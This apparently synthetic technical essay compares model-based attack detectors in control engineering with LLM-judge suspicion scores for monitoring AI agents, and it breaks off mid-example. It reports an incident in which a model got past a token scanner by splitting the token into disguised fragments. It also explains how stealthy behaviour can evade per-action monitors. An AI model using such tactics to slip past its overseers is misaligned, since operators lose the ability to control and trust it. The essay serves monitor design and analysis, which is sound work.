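# Monitoring AI agents with learned suspicion scores instead of model-based residuals

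## What is a residual, and what does a suspicion score put in its place?

Attack detection, a branch of control engineering, uses sensor readings to work out whether somebody is tampering with a machine that a computer runs over a network. Engineers call such machines cyber-physical systems, and examples include power grids, water works, chemical reactors and self-driving vehicles. The Stuxnet worm and the spoofing of a ship's GPS receiver are well-known cases of tampering. Engineers can usually write equations for how these machines behave, so their detectors predict each reading before it arrives and raise an alarm when the reading is too far from the prediction.

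AI agents also need monitoring. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, fetching web pages and calling other software. A language model doesn't come with equations of motion, so operators usually have a second language model, the judge, read the record of what the agent did and return a number for how suspicious it looks.

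Both monitors compare a number with a threshold, but they are less alike than this suggests. Starting from the equations that model the system, control engineers can prove how often a residual will raise a false alarm, how soon it will detect a given attack, and how much damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm.

### The residual

The textbook setting is a linear system with noise:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + v(k)

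y(k) = C x(k) + η(k)

Here x(k) is the state of the machine at step k (for example, its water levels, temperatures or speeds), u(k) is the controller's command, and y(k) is the vector of sensor readings. The matrix A maps the state at one step to the state at the next, B maps commands to changes in the state, and C maps the state to sensor readings. The terms v(k) and η(k) are random disturbances, usually assumed to be Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean zero and known covariance, and independent from step to step. The equations and the distribution of the disturbances together form the dynamics model.

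Nobody sees x(k) directly. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for systems of this kind, keeps a running estimate x̂(k) and corrects it with every reading. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use this form of it:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L z(k), with z(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

The residual z(k) is the measured reading minus the predicted one. When it comes from a Kalman filter, engineers also call it the innovation, because it is the new information in the reading. The gain L sets how much the residual affects the next estimate, and the designer picks L to minimize the estimate's average squared error.

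When nothing is wrong, each residual z(k) is a weighted sum of Gaussian disturbances, so it is Gaussian with mean zero. Its covariance is Σ = C P Cᵀ + R, where P is the covariance of the estimation error and R is the covariance of the sensor noise. P solves an equation in A, C and the two noise covariances, so the engineer can calculate Σ before the machine is switched on.

If a residual were correlated with earlier readings, a better filter could use those readings to reduce the prediction error. But the Kalman filter already makes the smallest error possible, so the residual must be uncorrelated with everything before it. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero correlation means independence, so the residual is also independent of everything before it.

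That last step requires Gaussian noise. A correctly tuned filter gives uncorrelated residuals whatever the noise distribution, but *When Stealth Requires Memory* (2026) points out that they are no longer independent if the noise isn't Gaussian. The sign of one residual can still be linked to the size of another. The classical counterpart in continuous time is that the attack-free innovation is a Brownian motion, a path whose increments are independent and Gaussian. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) takes this result as its starting point for innovation-based detectors.

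A detector then has to turn a vector of residuals into a decision. The most common choice is the chi-squared statistic

g(k) = z(k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z(k)

which measures the residual against its expected spread and squares the result. With m sensors and no attack, g(k) follows the chi-squared law with m degrees of freedom, which has mean m and variance 2m. This is its null distribution, the probability law of the monitored quantity when nothing is wrong. A one-sensor system, for example, gives a g(k) above 3.84 in 5% of normal steps. The threshold for any desired false-alarm rate follows by formula, as Bonczek and Bezzo (2021), in *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, show. When *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) puts its threshold at 16.7496 for a false-alarm rate of 0.005, the odd-looking figure is just the value that a chi-squared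 variable with five degrees of freedom exceeds once in 200 draws.

The chi-squared test looks at one step and then forgets it, so an attack that is faint and persistent can slip under it indefinitely. The CUSUM, a running sum that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, has a memory:

W(k) = max(0, W(k−1) + g(k) − b)

It raises an alarm when W(k) exceeds a threshold τ, then resets W(k) to zero. The constant b has to be larger than m, the average of g(k) in normal operation, or the sum will climb to the threshold even without an attack. Ideally the sum would accumulate the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the data's probability under attack divided by their probability without one. Murguia and Ruths use g(k) instead because computing the ratio requires knowing the probability distribution of the readings under attack, which the attacker chooses.

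### A tank with one sensor

Suppose the only state is the level of a water tank in centimetres, with A = B = C = 1, process noise of variance 1 and sensor noise of variance 2. The equation for P reduces to P² = P + 2, so P = 2, L = 0.5 and Σ = 4. A normal residual therefore has a standard deviation of 2 cm. A chi-squared threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm in 1% of normal steps.

The filter predicts 50 cm and the sensor reports 53. The residual is 3, the statistic is 9/4 = 2.25, and there is no alarm. With the pump idle, the next prediction is 50 + 0.5 × 3 = 51.5. If the sensor had reported 56, the residual would have been 6 and the statistic 9, and the alarm would have gone off.

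Now suppose an attacker controls the sensor and wants to send the controller readings that show the tank filling. The pump is idle and the prediction again starts at 50. The CUSUM uses b = 1.5 and τ = 6, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step | Predicted level | Reported level | Residual | g | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 54 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 52 | 56 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 54 | 58 | 4 | 4 | 7.5, alarm |

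The chi-squared test would never raise an alarm, however long the attack lasted, while the estimate climbed 2 cm a step. The CUSUM raises one at the third reading. An attacker who knows b can still evade the CUSUM by holding g at exactly 1.5, which keeps the sum at zero, but the estimate then climbs only about 1.2 cm a step.

### Measuring how far apart two laws are

Whether any test could do better depends on how much the data differ with and without the attack. Two measures of that difference are used throughout the field. A gentler attacker might add 2 cm to the first reading, 3 cm to the second, 4 cm to the third and so on. This moves the mean of the residual from 0 to 2 and keeps it there, while the variance stays at 4.

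The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two probability distributions give to the same event. For a single residual of the tank, this difference is largest for the event "above 1 cm", which has probability 69% under attack and 31% without, so the distance is 0.38. For any detector that decides from a single residual, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss must therefore add up to at least 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

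The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of one probability distribution from another is the average, under the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it equals the squared shift divided by twice the variance, here 4/8 = 0.5. Divergence adds up over independent steps, so ten readings give 5. If the operator tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test misses this attacker 74% of the time with one reading and about 6% of the time with ten. Over long runs, the divergence per step sets the exponential rate at which the miss probability falls. If the divergence is zero, no test can distinguish the two distributions. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) requires zero divergence for its strictest notion of stealth.

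### Where a suspicion score comes from

An agent leaves a record of its actions and observations, called a trajectory, instead of a stream of sensor readings. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) writes the trajectory as H(t) = (o(0), a(1), o(1), …, a(t), o(t)), which is the user's request followed by each action and the observation that came after it. A monitor v reads the trajectory and returns a score, S(t) = v(H(t)). The scores in *E-valuator* rate whether the agent is heading for a correct answer, whereas a suspicion score rates whether it is misbehaving, but the set-up is the same and v is a black box in both.

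In one real case, a user asked a coding agent to clean up old branches in a software repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a delete command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, that checks such commands before they run. The judge's input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own prose, which might sway the judge's decision, and tool outputs, which might carry planted instructions. The judge should block this deletion because the request was vague, the damage would be permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

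A suspicion score can be produced in several ways, but often the monitor writes it as text. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) write their reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10. This scale worked much better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to be rare. If the monitor refuses or produces no readable number, the pipeline records a 5, so a 5 can mean either moderate suspicion or no verdict.

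A single token can also serve as the score. The first stage of Anthropic's judge outputs one word, yes to block or no to allow, and only a yes sends the case to a second stage that reasons at length. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate word before it outputs one, so an operator with access to those probabilities can use the probability of "yes" as a finer score. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) counts token probabilities only as measures of confidence, though they look like statistical statements. It considers a procedure valid if its uncertainty statements have their advertised meaning under the conditions of actual use.

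Other scores come from a classifier that is trained for the purpose and generates no text. Developers fine-tune process-reward models, for example, to label each step of a trajectory correct or incorrect. The activation classifiers in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) are another example, and they inspect the agent's internal activity at every token it produces.

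The scorer doesn't have to be a language model either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used a small decision-tree classifier on weighted word counts to find agents that had falsely claimed success on the tau2-bench benchmark. When each method could flag 10% of trajectories for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the strongest language-model judge caught 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. This shows that a model that reads trajectories fluently may still score them poorly, but it hardly shows that judges are worse in general, since it covers only one kind of failure on one benchmark.

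Operators also have to choose how much of the trajectory to judge at once. Anthropic's judge evaluates one action at a time, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its subscription plans have run this way by default since August. OpenAI found that judging single actions was not enough for a model built to work for days or weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident in which a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at run time, where the scanner could not recognise it. Steps like these can each pass inspection even when together they amount to a break-in, so OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. Its August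 system combines the two approaches. The activation classifiers run on every token and pass anything doubtful to automated investigators, which examine tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. According to OpenAI, the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

A false-alarm rate, the probability that normal behaviour triggers an alarm, depends on the unit it is measured over. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, Anthropic measured a per-action rate of 8.5% for the first stage of its judge and 0.4% for the two stages together. At 0.4%, a session with 200 judged actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a user with unusual habits will trigger the judge repeatedly. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false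 alarm.

*StepShield* (2026) reports that a judge caught 95.4% of rogue trajectories and wrongly flagged 5.6% of normal ones, in a test set where 8.1% of trajectories were rogue. Among 1,000 such trajectories, the judge would flag 77 of the 81 rogue ones and 51 of the 919 normal ones, so about two in five alarms would be false.

No equation predicts the score in any of these systems. The filter predicts before the tank's next reading arrives that it should be 50 cm, give or take 2, but there is no such prediction for the score the judge should give an honest agent's next action. Honest agents' scores do follow some probability distribution, so a null distribution exists, but somebody has to collect honest trajectories and estimate it. Sadhuka and colleagues treat the scores of successful runs as draws from an unknown distribution, and they warn that scores at different steps generally depend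 on one another in complex ways. In Xie's method, the operator likewise has to estimate the behaviour of a "reference regime" before using it to set the alarm threshold.

### What the dynamics model supplied

The tank's detector got four things from its dynamics model. The first was the null distribution. An engineer could calculate Σ from the model's matrices and noise covariances, then use it to derive the chi-squared distribution and set the threshold, without any recorded data from normal operation. These figures are only as accurate as the model, so an engineer who uses the wrong sensor variance gets the wrong false-alarm rate.

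The model also supplied a statistic, the residual, that keeps all the information in the readings. Anyone who has the residuals, the commands and the filter's starting estimate can rebuild every reading by adding the first residual to the first prediction, using the result to compute the next prediction, and repeating. Any test on the raw readings can therefore be rewritten as a test on the residuals. The chi-squared statistic does lose information, because it discards the residuals' signs, and so does a test that looks at each step in isolation, because it ignores their order. Bonczek and Bezzo designed their detector to recover some of this lost information by tracking how the statistic rises and falls from one step to the next.

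The residual also links the detection statistic to physical harm, because the residual that the detector checks is the same quantity that corrects the filter's estimate, through the gain L. An attacker who stays below the tank's chi-squared threshold must keep the residual within 5.15 cm, and so can push the estimate at most about 2.6 cm per step away from the value predicted from the pump commands. Murguia and Ruths extend this reasoning to the state of the plant and derive an upper bound on how much an undetected attacker of a given class can degrade it.

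Finally, the model limited what an attacker could do. In their set-up, the attacker can only add a false signal to the sensor readings. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) lets the attacker replace the control inputs with any sequence that depends only on past events, not on future noise. Whatever the attacker injects must then pass through A, B and C like any other signal, and the water in the tank still follows the same equation.

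## What does stealth mean when the dynamics are known?

Control engineers use the word "stealthy" loosely, to mean that an attack sets off no alarms, that it sets off only as many as usual, or that no analysis of the readings could reveal it. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) separates and names several of these meanings.

The most important difference between definitions of stealth is whether they mention a detector. An attack has detector-relative stealth if a particular detector, with its threshold, raises no more alarms than usual. The steady attack on the tank, for example, was stealthy against the chi-squared test but not against the CUSUM. An attack has detector-independent stealth if no test on the available data can do much better than guessing.

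| Attack | Condition | Kind of stealth | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-alarm | The detection statistic never exceeds the threshold | Detector-relative | The attacker knows the detector and can rewrite the sensor readings |
| Hidden | Alarms occur at exactly the usual rate | Detector-relative | The same |
| ε-stealthy | No test that catches the attack can cut its false-alarm probability faster than about e^(−εk) over k steps | Detector-independent | Noise with a known law |
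| Strictly stealthy | The readings follow exactly their normal probability law | Detector-independent | Noise with a known law |
| Zero-dynamics | The attack leaves no trace in the readings at all | Detector-independent | No noise, and a system with a blind spot |

The definitions are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but not all of them are nested. A strictly stealthy attack is always also hidden, while an ε-stealthy attack may raise noticeably more alarms than usual.

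### Fooling one detector

In a zero-alarm attack, the attacker reads the true measurement, works out what the filter predicts, and sends the controller that prediction plus a residual small enough to avoid an alarm. The attacker who held the tank's residual at 4 cm did this to the chi-squared test. The attacker must know the model, the filter and the commands, and must be able to read and rewrite every sensor in real time. Against a CUSUM, the attacker also needs the running sum from just before the attack starts. Murguia and Ruths consider this a built-in advantage of the CUSUM, because the sum is never sent over the network, but they assume the attacker knows it so they can study the worst case.

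A weakness of zero-alarm attacks is that the false alarms stop. The tank's chi-squared test gives a false alarm in 1% of normal steps, so the probability of 500 normal steps without an alarm is only 0.7%. The detector doesn't check for such runs, but an operator might notice one.

A hidden attack triggers alarms at the normal rate, so an absence of alarms doesn't reveal it. On the tank, the attacker could hold the residual at the threshold of 5.15 cm for 99 steps out of 100 and set it to any value on the remaining step. A residual of 1,000 cm would shift the estimate by 500 cm and trigger only one alarm, which the operator was expecting anyway. The definition counts alarms and ignores how far the statistic exceeds the threshold, so this attack qualifies as hidden even though anyone who looked at the size of the residual would be suspicious.

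Because the dynamics are known, engineers can calculate what these attackers are able to achieve. They do it with a reachable set, which contains every state, or every estimation error, that an attacker can bring about while respecting the constraint. Under a zero-alarm attack on the sensors, the part of the estimation error that the attack causes obeys

e(k+1) = A e(k) − L Σ^(1/2) q(k), with |q(k)|² ≤ α

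where q(k) is the residual that the attacker chose, in units of its normal spread, and α is the chi-squared threshold. Each step adds a push of limited size, and A determines whether earlier pushes fade or grow.

Suppose the tank leaks a tenth of its level at each step, so A is 0.9. The recalculated filter has L = 0.42 and Σ = 3.76. With the same threshold of 6.63, each push is at most 2.1 cm, and the pushes' total effect cannot exceed 2.1/(1 − 0.9) = 21 cm. A CUSUM with b = 1.5 allows a sustained push of only 1 cm per step, which lowers the long-run limit to 10 cm. Without the leak, A is 1 and earlier pushes never fade, so neither detector limits the total.

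The ratio between the two limits is √(α/b), and Murguia and Ruths derive the same ratio for systems with many states. Their example is a simulated chemical reactor with a heat exchanger, which has four states and three sensors. With both detectors tuned to a 2% false-alarm rate, α was 9.83 and b was 6. The bound on the attacker's error was therefore 1.28 times as large under the chi-squared test as under the CUSUM, a fairly modest advantage for the CUSUM, which has a memory.

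When a system has several states, engineers usually can't compute the exact reachable set, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, also shrink the ellipsoid by redesigning the filter. Setting the filter's gain L to zero would make a sensor attacker powerless, but the filter would then ignore its sensors, so they require the new gain to keep the filter's sensitivity to noise within a fixed limit. In their two-state example, the first entry of the gain fell from 1.16 in the original design to 0.13 in the optimal one.

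Hidden attacks have no such bound. Murguia and Ruths point out that if an operator watches only the alarm rate, the attacker can inject arbitrarily large signals. Hashemi and colleagues simulated this on a two-sensor system with a 5% false-alarm rate. Their attackers held the statistic at the threshold 95% of the time and sent it higher the other 5%. The region the system reached hardly changed when the higher values were up to twice the threshold, but it grew distinctly when they were ten and a hundred times the threshold. Both papers get a finite bound only by cutting off the rarest residuals and calculating what the attacker can do with the rest.

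Monitoring the mean and covariance of the residuals as well would help, because the attacker would have to keep these normal too. With one sensor and a 5% false-alarm rate, at most 4% of residuals could then exceed five normal standard deviations, and at most 2% could exceed about seven. These figures come from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average.

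### Fooling every detector

Instead of adding detectors one at a time, we can ask what the best possible detector could do. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* answers this for an attacker who replaces the controller's commands. After k readings, the controller must decide whether an attack is in progress. Any rule for deciding counts as a detector. Let p_F be the probability that the rule declares an attack when there is none, and p_D the probability that it declares an attack when there is one.

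p_D and p_F are informative only together. A detector that always raises the alarm has p_D = 1 but also p_F = 1, and one that ignores the readings and guesses at random has p_D = p_F. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector does better than random guessing, meaning that none achieves p_F < p_D at any step. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test between two given probability distributions, this happens exactly when the KL divergence between the distributions of attacked and normal readings is zero at every step.

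Few attackers can manage that, so the paper adds a graded version. Take any detector that keeps its miss probability, 1 − p_D, at or below some fixed level δ. The attack is ε-stealthy if every such detector satisfies

limsup −(1/k) log p_F(k) ≤ ε as k → ∞

ε is the upper limit on the exponential rate at which any detector can reduce false alarms while still catching the attack. At ε = 0.1, the false-alarm probability can fall roughly as fast as e^(−0.1k) over k steps, reaching about 1 in 22,000 after 100 steps. At ε = 0.01, it falls only to about 0.37 after 100 steps. The earlier tank calculation fixed the false-alarm probability and found how fast misses fall, whereas here the miss probability is fixed and false alarms fall. The two exponential rates generally differ because KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the one that applies here is the divergence of the attacked law from the normal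 one.

The log-likelihood ratio connects ε to KL divergence, because its average during an attack is the KL divergence. If the divergence grows by 0.1 per step, the ratio rises by about 0.1 per step while the attack lasts. In normal operation, the probability that the ratio exceeds λ at any given step is at most e^(−λ). After k steps, a detector that sets λ just below 0.1k will therefore catch most attacks, with a false-alarm probability of at most about e^(−0.1k). By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, no detector that catches most attacks can make the false-alarm probability fall at a faster exponential rate. So an attack is ε-stealthy when its long-run divergence per step is at most ε.

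This argument only works if the ratio settles near its average, so the paper requires the attacked readings to be ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run match averages over many runs. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin once and launches a strong attack only on heads. The average divergence still grows at every step, but half of this attacker's runs are normal. To flag 90% of the attacker's runs, a detector would also have to flag at least 80% of normal runs, however long it waited. The paper assumes ergodicity only when it infers ε-stealth from a low divergence rate, and not for the converse, that ε-stealth implies a low divergence rate. The coin toss seems to break the converse too, at least when δ is small. The harm bound that follows is therefore safest as a claim about attacks whose divergence rate is at most ε.

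The KL divergence is the same for the residuals as for the readings, because the controller can convert either record into the other, and processing data can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions (the data-processing inequality).

Working with residuals has a practical benefit, because normal residuals are independent Gaussians with known covariance. The divergence then splits into two parts at each step:

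divergence added = I(past residuals; present residual) + D(present residual ‖ normal residual)

The term I is the mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the present residual from the earlier ones. An attacker can therefore leave evidence by giving the residuals the wrong distribution or by making them depend on earlier residuals.

For example, an attacker who controls the tank's sensor could make each residual have exactly the right distribution, with mean 0 and variance 4, but give neighbouring residuals a correlation of 0.5. The chi-squared test would still raise alarms in exactly 1% of steps, so it would not reveal the attack. But the mutual information between neighbouring residuals is −½ log(1 − 0.25), or 0.144 per step. A test that compared neighbouring residuals could reduce its false-alarm probability to about 1 in 10,000 within about 64 steps.

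### How much harm an ε-stealthy attacker can do

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* measures harm by the filter's long-run average squared error in predicting the readings, in units of the normal residual variance. Without an attack, this equals tr(PW), where W = Cᵀ Σ⁻¹ C and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the original tank, without the leak, it is 2/4 = 0.5.

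The attacker acts on the commands and can't foresee the sensor noise. The variance of the residual is therefore the squared error of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor noise, and any extra error shows up, one for one, as extra variance in the residual. Say that the attack multiplies the residual variance by d. Of all the ways to do this, the least conspicuous is to keep the residuals Gaussian and independent, because a Gaussian law has the greatest entropy for its variance. The divergence per step is then ½(d − 1 − log d). Setting this equal to ε gives

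d = 2ε + 1 + log d

Let d(ε) be the root that is at least 1. For a system with N outputs (the number of sensors, written m earlier), the general bound is

harm ≤ tr(PW) + N (d(ε/N) − 1)

With one output, d is about 1.77 when ε = 0.1 and about 1.21 when ε = 0.01. On the tank, the largest mean squared error is 4d − 2 square centimetres.

| ε | d(ε) | Largest typical error of the estimate | Steps until false alarms can fall to about 1 in 10,000 |
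|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 cm (normal) | never |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.69 cm | 920 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 2.26 cm | 92 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 4.00 cm | 9 |

The typical error is the root mean square. The last column is only a rough guide because it uses e^(−εk). Still, an attacker gains little by accepting quicker detection. Even one willing to be found within about nine steps can't quite triple the filter's normal error.

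The trade is less favourable to the defender when ε is small, because d − 1 is then close to 2√ε and shrinks much more slowly than ε. An attacker who goes from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 takes ten times as long to detect but still keeps more than a quarter of the added error variance. At large ε, the bound grows in proportion to ε.

To reach the bound for the tank at ε = 0.1, the attacker draws a fresh Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 1.76 cm at each step, subtracts half of the number drawn at the previous step, and adds the result to the pump command. The subtraction cancels the lingering effect of the previous draw on the filter, so the residuals stay independent. Their standard deviation rises from 2 cm to 2.66 cm. The chi-squared test then raises an alarm in about 5.3% of steps, up from 1%, so an ε-stealthy attack is not necessarily hidden.

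None of those random numbers depends on the water level. In general, the paper finds that an attacker who knows the model needs only one more piece of information, the command the controller meant to send. Knowing the state as well doesn't let the attacker do any more damage.

The bound is exact for right-invertible systems, which roughly means the attacker has enough inputs to steer every output independently. The bound still holds for other systems, but the attacker may not be able to reach it. In an example with two inputs and three sensors, the paper's improvised attack came fairly close to the bound but did not reach it.

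Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, study the reverse problem of how small the divergence rate can be when the attacker must disturb the state by a given amount. Their system is linear, stable and Gaussian, with a single state, and the attack signal is independent of everything else in the system. The expression ½(d − 1 − log d) appears again, but it now applies at each frequency separately, and d is the ratio of attacked to normal output power. The optimal attack puts most of its power at the frequencies where the normal output already fluctuates most. To design it, the attacker only needs to know how the system maps inputs to outputs and the normal output spectrum. Someone with enough recorded data could probably estimate both without seeing the equations, so keeping the model secret is weak protection.

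### Where the bound gives out

At ε = 0, d is 1 and the added harm is zero, so a strictly stealthy attacker can't degrade the filter's predictions. This is probably the most attractive result in the field, because it means that any damaging attack must leave some evidence. But it assumes a linear system with Gaussian noise and no invariant zeros, and an attacker who tampers only with the actuators. The result can fail if even one of these conditions is relaxed.

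The restriction to actuators excludes attacks on sensors. Suppose an attacker on the tank's sensor replaces each true reading with the filter's prediction plus a fresh Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The residuals then have exactly the same distribution as without an attack, so the divergence is zero and the attack is strictly stealthy. But the filter gets no information about the real tank, so the variance of its error grows by 2 cm² at every step. After 100 steps it reaches 202 cm², which makes a typical error of 14 cm.

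An invariant zero is a growth rate at which an input can move the state without affecting the output. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* credits Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013) with showing that, in systems without noise, an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics, which are the motions of the state that produce no output. For example, suppose two tanks are joined by a pipe and one sensor measures their combined volume. An attacker who controls a pump in the pipe can empty one tank into the other without changing the sensor reading. Noise doesn't make this attack easier to detect, because the attack has no effect on the sensor. The paper excludes such cases with an assumption that guarantees, among other things, that the readings eventually determine the whole state, which they don't in the tank example.

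Defining stealth by a rate has another limitation, which is that small divergences add up. An attack with a divergence of 0.01 per step seems very hard to detect, but after 1,000 steps the total is 10, and a good test will usually have found it by then. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, object that a rate-based attack can stay undetected only for a bounded time. They want an attack to count as stealthy only if it remains so at every step after it begins.

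To get this, the definition has to limit the total divergence over the whole run, not the divergence per step. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the total never exceeds 0.02, no detector's p_D can exceed its p_F by more than 0.1, no matter how long it collects data.

Even this strict requirement leaves the attacker with unlimited power over some systems. One example is a plant with one state and the same noise as the tank, but with A = 1.1, so that deviations grow by 10% per step unless the controller corrects them. A drone or a balancing robot behaves somewhat like this. The attacker subtracts a made-up offset from every sensor reading. The offset starts at 0.1 cm and grows by 10% per step.

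The true state minus the offset obeys the plant's own equation. The readings therefore look like those of a healthy plant that started 0.1 cm from its actual starting point, and the filter corrects such a small displacement within a few steps. Over an endless run, the total divergence is about 0.0016, so no detector can beat guessing by more than about three percentage points. The controller keeps the falsified state on target, which forces the true state to follow the offset, and by step 100 the offset is nearly 14 metres.

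Khazraei and colleagues prove similar results for a much broader class of systems, in which the plant is nonlinear and the controller uses cameras and other sensors whose output a neural network may interpret. In their example of a lane-keeping car, the attacker feeds the controller a sequence of images that show the car in a false position. These images don't have to resemble the true ones, whereas research on image classifiers usually considers small changes to an image. The attacker may also have to compromise other sensors so that their readings agree with the images.

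They give sufficient conditions under which an attacker can force such a plant into an unsafe region without detection by any detector. In their analysis, the attacker needs full knowledge of the plant's dynamics. An attacker who also has an accurate running estimate of the state can come arbitrarily close to strict stealth. Without that estimate, stealth depends on how well the controller performs in normal operation and on how far the attacker wants to push the plant. Linear plants are easier to attack stealthily because the attacker can calculate the offset in advance without knowing the state, as in the example above.

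They also find that in nonlinear systems, a controller that returns the plant to its operating point faster gives the attacker stronger guarantees of stealth. The reason is presumably the same as in the linear example, where the only evidence is a small initial displacement that a good controller quickly erases. The harm depends instead on how fast the plant diverges without correction.

The reachable-set papers exclude these plants by assuming that the system is stable without control. This is reasonable for a leaky tank or many chemical processes, but it leaves out much of what people most want to protect. An engineer with a correct dynamics model can calculate whether there is a limit on harm, but the model doesn't guarantee one.

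### The premises

The results rest on the following premises, though no single result uses all of them.

1. The defender has a correct dynamics model, including the noise covariances.
2. The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, so normal residuals are too. The harm bound and the exact chi-squared thresholds both use this. The stealthy attacks on nonlinear plants also assume Gaussian noise, although the plant itself need not be linear.
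3. The filter has settled into its steady state before the attack begins, and the plant's normal behaviour doesn't change.
4. The attacker enters through a stated channel. This is the commands for the ε-stealth bound, the sensors for the reachable sets, and the sensors and cameras for the attacks on perception.
5. The attacker can't foresee future noise, and the plant goes on obeying the same equations during the attack.
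6. The system has no invariant zeros (for the ε-stealth bound), or it is stable without control (for the reachable sets).
7. The attacked readings are ergodic, wherever a divergence rate stands for how quickly a detector can find the attack.
8. The harm is an error in a quantity that the model ties to the residual. The ε-stealth bound covers errors in predicted readings, and the reachable sets cover errors in the estimate and the state.
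9. The attacker knows the model. This is a worst-case assumption, so the limits on harm still hold against an attacker who knows less.

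## What does stealth mean when the detector is a learned score?

Both kinds of stealth still make sense for a judge, even though it has no matrices or noise covariances. An agent can be stealthy against one particular judge, or against every test that anyone could run on its trajectory. The operator can now check only stealth against the judge, which gives no information about harm.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* defines detector-independent stealth for a machine with known equations, but the definition needs only two probability laws to compare. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) applies the same idea to an agent that acts to earn a reward, while an adversary tries to lower that reward by interfering with what the agent observes. The adversary assumes that the victim uses the best possible test for an attack, so it must keep the KL divergence of the normal law of the whole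 trajectory from the attacked law below a limit ε. When ε = 0, the attack is called "perfect", which corresponds to strict stealth. Because the divergence is taken in the opposite direction from the one in the control bound, it limits how fast misses can fall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

A language-model agent's trajectories also follow one law when the agent is honest and another when it misbehaves, but nobody can write down either law. The operator can sample honest trajectories, but the attacker chooses the law for misbehavior and doesn't reveal it.

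### A score can only lose information

Let X be the trajectory, P its law under honest behaviour and Q its law under misbehaviour. The judge computes a score s(X), which has its own laws, P_s and Q_s. The data-processing inequality relates the two pairs:

KL(Q_s ‖ P_s) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) states the data-processing inequality for any quantity computed from the data and for a family of divergences that includes total variation distance. It holds because anyone who has the trajectory can run the judge and then apply any test to the score, so every test on scores is also a test on trajectories.

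Judges' scores often vary randomly, so the same trajectory can get a 3 on one reading and a 4 on the next. The inequality still holds, because this randomness carries no information about the agent. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* found that the variation between readings was small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of test trajectories.

A statistic loses nothing when it is sufficient, meaning that the ratio of the two laws depends on the data only through the statistic. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves that the two sides are equal in this case. For KL divergence the converse also holds, a result that goes back to Kullback and Leibler. So if the divergence is finite, a statistic that isn't sufficient always loses something. Any reversible transformation is sufficient. The Kalman filter's residuals are a reversible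 transformation of the readings, so they lose nothing, whatever the attacker does.

A judge's score is very far from reversible. In one of the synthetic datasets in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, the median transcript had about 21,800 tokens, and the monitor reduced each transcript to a whole number from 1 to 10. The researchers had already removed the agent's reasoning from the transcripts, which was sensible because a model's stated reasoning can be illegible or unfaithful to what it does. A real judge might even do better with a shorter record, because the inequality applies to the best possible test, which the operator doesn't have.

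A score with only three possible values can still preserve all the relevant information, if the right trajectories share a value.

### Four kinds of action

Consider an agent that takes one of four kinds of action at each step, independently of what it did before.

| Action | Probability if honest | Probability if misbehaving | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Edit a file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 |
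| Upload to the company's server | 0.099 | 0.001 | 4 |
| Upload to an outside server | 0.001 | 0.099 | 4 |

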